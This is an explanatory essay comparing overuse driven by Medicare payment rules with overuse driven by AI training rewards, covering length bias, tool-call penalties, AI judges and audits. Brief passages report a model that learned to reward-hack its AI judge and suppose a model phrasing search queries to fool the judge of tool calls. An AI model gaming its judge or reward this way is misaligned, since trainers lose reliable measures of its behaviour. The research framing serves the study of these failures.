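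They suspect that most of the problem came from generating the simulated responses with different software from the kind ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. Simulating tool use remains difficult because a model's next step depends on what the browser returns, and a web page may have changed since the original conversation. But this difficulty can't fully explain the problem, because the forecast for misstated tool results was accurate to within about 5%.

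In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools in coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They gave it a copy of the code, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real continuation with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%. The researchers did not test whether this improvement would have corrected the forecast for ChatGPT's browser.

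The method was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the other 9. Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

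A simulation can forecast overuse only if the grader can distinguish it from justified use. If a simulation forecasts that browser calls will double, the new model may be wasting twice as many calls, or it may be looking up facts that the previous model guessed.

### Which methods can show overuse?

Each method has characteristic errors, so the best choice depends on whether false accusations or missed cases would be more costly.

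| Method | Common cause of false alarms | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hours implied by bills | Miscounted services | Unneeded care in a normal working week |
| Rewritten answers | Rewrites that change more than the form | Features that nobody thought to test |
| Withholding the tool | Correct answers by luck | Wasted calls on problems the model cannot solve |
| Record review | Poor notes about necessary care | Unneeded care with convincing notes |
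| Deployment simulation | Mistakes by the grader | Behaviour that depends on realistic tools |

Withholding the tool and reviewing records for medical need are the most direct tests of overuse. Rewritten answers can also show overuse if readers judge the same pairs. Neither the hours test nor a comparison of total use with and without a payment can show it, although the comparison is the best evidence that the payment had an effect.

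To show that a proxy caused overuse, researchers must measure both whether the action was needed and how the payment or reward affected its use. For example, they could train one version of a model with a bonus for using a tool and another without it, then give both the same 100 problems. Repeated attempts at those problems without the tool would help them judge which tool calls were worthwhile.

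| Training | Total calls | Worthwhile calls | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without bonus | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| With bonus | 70 | 45 | 25 |

The bonus led to 40 more calls, of which 20 were overuse and 20 corrected underuse. Another five unnecessary calls occurred even without the bonus, so it accounts for only 20 of the 25. The researchers would have to test each version of the model separately without the tool, because training may have changed which problems it can solve alone.

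An insurer could have experts judge whether treatments from before and after a fee change were justified, without telling them which period each record came from. The comparison would be less reliable if the fee also gave doctors a reason to write more persuasive notes, because the reviewers would then mistake some of the overuse that the fee caused for justified care.

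## What corrects overuse, and what does the correction cost?

If an insurer finds that its therapy fee is causing unnecessary sessions, it can pay a fixed sum instead, make extra sessions expensive for the provider, pay only where patients need therapy, or have reviewers check the claims. AI developers can make similar corrections when a reward leads a model to write too much or call too many tools. Each of these corrections has reduced overuse in some settings, but each also creates a new incentive for providers or models.

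### Paying a fixed sum

When Medicare stopped paying nursing homes by the therapy minute, therapy fell quickly and patients did not clearly fare worse. Hospitals have had fixed payments since the 1980s, and usually receive the same amount for a given diagnosis whether the patient stays one night or six. This removed the reward for extra days but had the side effect of rewarding extra admissions. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) reports that MedPAC came to believe hospitals were admitting patients for stays of two days or less because these were so profitable.

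A fixed sum can also lead to too little care. Ellis and McGuire's compromise was to pay a fixed sum plus part of the cost of each service. The right share depends on *a*, the weight a clinician gives to patients' benefit, which varies among clinicians. In the earlier example, a session costs 40 and patients' benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so 60% of patients should have therapy. Suppose half the clinicians have *a* = 0.25 and the other half have *a* = 1.

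| Payment per session, on top of any fixed sum | Patients treated if a = 0.25 | Patients treated if a = 1 | Average net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 9 |
| 20 | 20% | 80% | 13 |
| 30 | 60% | 90% | 15.75 |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 10 |

Both mixed payments do better than paying nothing per session or paying the full cost, but no single payment suits both groups of clinicians. At a payment of 20, the less devoted clinicians don't treat two-thirds of the patients who should have therapy, while a quarter of the patients treated by the more devoted clinicians gain less than the session costs.

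### Taking length out of the reward

The equivalent in AI is to stop a reward model from scoring the feature. Developers can do this for length by choosing training comparisons in which longer answers have no advantage. *One Bias After Another* tests this method on school arithmetic problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

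An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. This is a clear case of overcorrection, because a short wrong answer to an arithmetic problem is of little use, even if readers dislike padding.

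Editing the reward models' internal activity reduced both errors. The difference between the average activity for padded and unpadded correct answers served as the direction representing length, and the edit removed that direction before the model calculated its score. Accuracy on a general benchmark did not fall significantly. The same kind of edit worked poorly for sycophancy, which no single direction seems to represent.

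Developers can also correct the scores afterwards. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares three methods. One subtracts a point per 1,000 characters. Another estimates how scores usually change with length and subtracts that estimate. The third holds constant the small share of internal units whose activity tracks length and other superficial features. The table shows how often one reward model chose the better of two answers. The better answer had the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the plainer style in the hard ones.

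| Correction | Easy comparisons | Hard comparisons | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed charge for length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Internal units held constant | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the estimated effect of length made the reward model much more accurate on good plain answers and much less accurate on good elaborate ones, leaving its overall accuracy unchanged. Holding the internal units constant avoided the loss on elaborate answers, but it hardly reduced the bias in this reward model.

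The same researchers used corrected scores from a second reward model to train a Llama model. The fixed penalty made its answers 28% shorter. An AI judge preferred them to GPT-4 Turbo's answers 40.2% of the time, down from 47.5% without the penalty. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate was 44.5% with the penalty, up from 37.5% without it. The unadjusted rate may be too low because the shorter answers left out words the judge liked but readers didn't need, while the adjusted rate may not reflect the loss of useful information.

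### Charging for tool calls

A small penalty per tool call can correct overuse. Zeng and colleagues' penalty of 0.05 removed most calls on school arithmetic without reducing accuracy, but the same penalty may be too high for a long task. If ten searches raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 70%, they add 0.3 to the expected reward but the penalties subtract 0.5, so training would teach the model to stop searching.

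Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, designed a penalty that falls mainly on easy questions. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the training software prevents it from using tools in at least two of the attempts. In the main experiments, the software then multiplies an attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−(c − m))

where d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in the attempt, and m is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt. Attempts without calls keep their full reward.

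A correct attempt that makes two more calls than necessary keeps about 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, and about 89% if only two were. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however many calls it took, which isn't true when each call carries a fixed penalty.

In three small models, the method raised average scores by 7% to 10% and reduced tool calls by 18% to 25%, both as relative changes from standard training. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the average score over nine tests rose from 54.2 to 58.2, and tool calls fell from 1.81 to 1.48 per question.

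But the whole reduction came from the four sets of factual questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. On the five mathematics tests, calls rose from 0.96 to 0.99 per question. The trained model still made about one call for every school arithmetic problem, although the original model could solve 90.2% of them without tools. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced repeated searches but not the use of programs for simple arithmetic. One possible reason is that the attempts without tools came with an instruction not to use them, so the model may have learned to work without tools only when told to.

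It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from penalizing calls less on hard questions. The method also gives extra weight to words the model was unsure of. Removing that weighting reduced accuracy on one mathematics test by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for removing the penalty. Chen and colleagues argue that uniform penalties discourage useful calls, but their main comparison did not include a method that uses one.

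### Asking a judge whether the call was needed

A trainer can ask another AI model to judge whether each tool call is needed, instead of inferring need from difficulty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Spurious Tool Use*, on a kind of overuse they had created themselves. They trained a Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which often require a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, for which a search is useless. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web-index label.

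The model learned to search when it saw the tag. It searched on 40.1% of school arithmetic problems with the tag added and 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

The correction used a small OpenAI model to classify, from the question and the tool call, whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each call labeled unnecessary reduced the trained model's reward by 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.8%.

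These figures do not show that the model learned when to search. Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well. They also trained one model per condition, so some of the rise in accuracy may be due to chance.

Changing the training data may correct overuse with fewer drawbacks. The researchers used a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, and varied the share of questions with the cue that required a search. When the share was 80%, the cue raised unnecessary searches by 8 to 12 percentage points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. If this holds for other cues, developers could prevent some overuse by making sure that superficial features don't predict which tool to use.

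### When the judge is also a proxy

The judge's verdict is only a proxy for need. It can be wrong, and a high penalty makes its mistakes costly. Suppose a search raises the chance of a correct answer from n to q, and the judge wrongly calls the search unnecessary in a share f of cases. With a penalty of 0.5, training favours the search only if

q − n > 0.5 × f

If a search raises accuracy from 30% to 50%, training will discourage it once the judge is wrong more than 40% of the time. If it raises accuracy from 50% to 55%, training will discourage it once the judge's error rate exceeds 10%. The judge is therefore most likely to eliminate searches that help only a little.

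Some errors will be systematic. Yang and colleagues' judge bases its decisions on what a competent model could do, even if the model in training is weaker. It will therefore penalise a weak model for looking up a fact that only a stronger model would remember, which may teach the weak model to guess. A medical reviewer makes a similar mistake by refusing a scan that the patient's doctor needs because an experienced specialist could have managed without it.

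A model in training can also learn to influence its judge. In the experiment with AI judges described earlier, a model learned to earn high scores by reward hacking. The judge of tool calls reads the search query that the model writes, so the model might learn to phrase its queries to make a search look necessary. The judge has instructions not to rely on the wording, but it may not follow them.

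### Measuring whether the tool helps

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, measured need by testing the model itself. Their model answers questions about images and can call tools that read text, find objects or count them. Before reinforcement learning, it attempted each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made another eight attempts with tools available. The size of the tool bonus depended on the results:

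| Result before reinforcement learning | Questions | Bonus for a correct answer with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct answers with tools, and at most one without in the same eight attempts | 8,460 | 0.5 |
| Only one correct answer with tools | 6,481 | 0.2 |
| 9 to 15 of 16 correct without tools | 9,980 | 0 |

With no bonus, the model stopped using tools, as Kim and colleagues' model nearly did. With a bonus of 0.2 on every question, it scored lower on all nine tests than with the targeted bonus and made more useless calls, such as redisplaying an unchanged image. On a test of small details in large images, it scored 77.0%, the same as before reinforcement learning, compared with 85.9% with the targeted bonus. The targeted bonus averages about 0.22 over all the training questions, so its advantage probably came from where it applied, not from its total size.

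Luck can still make a tool appear necessary when it isn't. Suppose a question is so hard that the model is right 10% of the time with or without tools, and that it always uses a tool when one is available. In eight attempts, it has a 19% chance of being right at least twice and a 38% chance of being right exactly once. More than half of such questions would therefore carry a bonus for using a tool that does not help.

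The labels can also go out of date. Mao and colleagues set them before reinforcement learning and did not update them, so if the model later learns to read small text unaided, it still earns the bonus for calling the text reader. Relabeling would help, but labeling the 24,921 training questions took at least 518,000 attempts, compared with about 184,000 for training to the version they report. A medical payer that wanted to pay for need would face a similar problem, because a RAND panel would have to rate each kind of patient and revise the ratings as treatments improved.

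### Auditing hospitals after they are paid

An insurer can check some claims for unnecessary care without changing its payment rule. Medicare hired private companies to find such care and reclaim the payments for it. At the programme's peak, the companies examined 4% of hospital admissions and recovered 1% of Medicare's payments for hospital stays.

The auditors chose the claims most likely to contain errors, so a simple comparison of audited and unaudited hospitals would be misleading. Shi compared neighbouring hospitals that had different auditors, some much more aggressive than others, before and after the programme expanded in 2011. Auditing one more percentage point of admissions reduced admissions by 2%, or about two stays for each extra audit. Admissions stayed lower in later years, when there were fewer audits.

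Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on auditing. About nine-tenths of the savings came from hospital stays that the audits deterred, so counting only recovered payments would miss most of the savings. Auditing has this advantage over correcting individual bills because a hospital that expects an audit can avoid unnecessary admissions.

Complying with the audits raised hospitals' administrative costs by $178 to $218 for each $1,000 that Medicare saved, or roughly $4 to $6 for every dollar spent on auditing. Most of this was a one-time increase when the programme expanded, and part of it paid for software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules. Medicare's savings were not all a gain to society, because short stays had been profitable and some of the money was profit that hospitals lost.

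To find out whether patients suffered, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred auditors from reviewing stays that lasted past two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department at 11:30 p.m. passed a second midnight after 24.5 hours, but one who arrived an hour later needed 47.5 hours. The later patient was therefore more likely to face an audit, although arriving an hour later has little to do with how ill someone is.

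Hospitals admitted fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. Among patients of moderate severity, the chance of admission fell by up to 25%. Yet these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, which suggests that most did not need to be admitted. Return visits are an incomplete measure of harm, however, because they don't count a patient who spent a painful week at home.

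The two-midnight rule also creates a new threshold. A hospital can protect a payment from audit by keeping the patient past the second midnight, much as long-term care hospitals kept patients until the "magic day".

### Asking permission before treatment

Under *prior authorization*, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor first explains why the patient needs it. The explanation gives the insurer information, and the effort of writing it discourages doctors who don't think the treatment matters much. But because the doctor who wants the treatment also supplies the evidence, doctors can exaggerate need in these requests just as they can in bills.

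In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of requiring permission for prescription drugs. Medicare randomly assigns many low-income members to a drug plan if they do not choose one, and plans restrict different drugs. The researchers could therefore compare similar people who did and did not need permission for the same drug. These members pay almost nothing for their drugs, so differences in price cannot explain the results.

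Requiring permission reduced the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who went without it took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The restrictions reduced drug spending by $96 per member per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs.

The researchers estimated patients' losses from how people responded to drug prices before and after they qualified for the low-income subsidy. If the restrictions screened out the patients who valued the drugs least, the lost drugs were worth about $56 per member per year. If they screened out patients at random, the figure was about $207. Subtracting paperwork costs and these losses from the savings gives a result between a gain of $30 and a loss of $121 per member per year.

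Even this wide range depends on doubtful assumptions. Patients may not know how much a drug helps them. The savings are also measured at the price insurers pay, and for patented drugs much of that price may be profit for the manufacturer. Direct estimates of the effect on health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real improvement.

Insurers require paperwork for every patient who needs a restricted drug, even when the need is obvious. They limited the cost of this paperwork by mostly restricting expensive drugs that few people take. Brot and colleagues estimate that if insurers required permission for every drug, the added paperwork would cost more than the added restrictions saved. Audits avoid much of this burden because reviewers examine only a small share of cases, although providers may still prepare for audits that never happen.

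### Reviewers who earn money from refusals

The auditors in Shi's study earned a share of the payments they corrected, and Medicare's 2026 WISeR model pays its contractors a share of the spending they avert. This gives reviewers a reason to look carefully for unnecessary care, but their pay is itself tied to a form-based proxy. Medicare can count refusals and the money they save far more easily than it can tell whether each refusal was right.

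Suppose a contractor earns $500 for refusing a $5,000 treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. If Medicare takes the fee back whenever an appeal succeeds, but patients successfully appeal only 10% of wrongful refusals, the contractor still earns an average of $450 per wrongful refusal. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, Medicare would also have to charge the contractor more than $4,500 for each successful appeal.

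Independent doctors could instead re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. A flat fee per review would remove the reason to refuse, but also the reason to examine a difficult case closely.

Shi found that auditors paid a contingency fee reduced admissions without a detectable rise in return visits, which is some evidence that the audits did not seriously harm patients. But those auditors reviewed care that hospitals had already provided. If they wrongly rejected a claim, the hospital lost money, but the patient had still been treated. Under prior authorization, a wrongful refusal can leave the patient without treatment, so the same fee could do more harm.

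### When the overuse moves elsewhere

A correction can reduce the overuse it targets but lead to overuse of something else, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. For example, their length penalty, described earlier, made a model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They repeated the training four times at each of three settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

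*One Bias After Another* helps to explain why confidence increased. It tested five reward models, including the one Lamparth and colleagues used, and found that all five scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same answer with an expression of doubt. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" also adds several tokens, so a penalty for length further favors answers without it. This explanation fits the results, but neither paper tests it directly.

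Researchers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed collection of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection. Suppose a reward model gives a point for each correct fact, a point for each extra paragraph and a point for sounding certain. If all the answers in the collection sound equally certain, removing the points for paragraphs will make its ranking of them perfect. A model in training can still earn the point for certainty by writing answers that sound more certain than any in the collection.

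The remedy is to train a model with the corrected reward, or use that reward to choose the best of several answers, and then measure other features as well as the one the correction targets. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. They classified 30 published corrections and found that none had enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

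*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this standard. The method checks which features most affect a reward model's scores in the data at hand, then reduces the model's dependence on several of them at once. It improved average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on the hard comparisons from the table above, but that result alone proves little, since a correction that goes too far can also do well on them.

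The better evidence comes from two language models trained with one edited reward model. A separate AI judge rated their answers as less padded and less sycophantic, but similar in quality. It is therefore unlikely that flattery replaced length, though a feature the judge did not rate may still have become more common.

Similar shifts occur in medical billing. Fixed payments ended the reward for long hospital stays, and stays that were too short became a concern. When Medicare changed its payment thresholds for home-health therapy, the number of visits moved towards the new thresholds. Since a 2019 reform, nursing homes' payments have depended on patients' recorded conditions instead of therapy minutes, so Medicare has to watch for upcoding. But a shift does not always follow. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that nursing homes kept hip-fracture patients longer after the reform.

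Researchers can study how providers respond to a new payment rule, which gives payers an advantage over developers who rely on a fixed collection of answers. But researchers who look only at the service the rule was meant to reduce can miss a shift to other practices, such as false diagnoses, which a count of therapy minutes would not reveal.

The new problem can also be worse than the old one. If a language model replaces padding with false confidence, the reader saves some time but is more likely to believe a wrong answer. By contrast, if a nursing home replaces unneeded therapy with a false code, Medicare still loses money but the patient is spared exhausting sessions.
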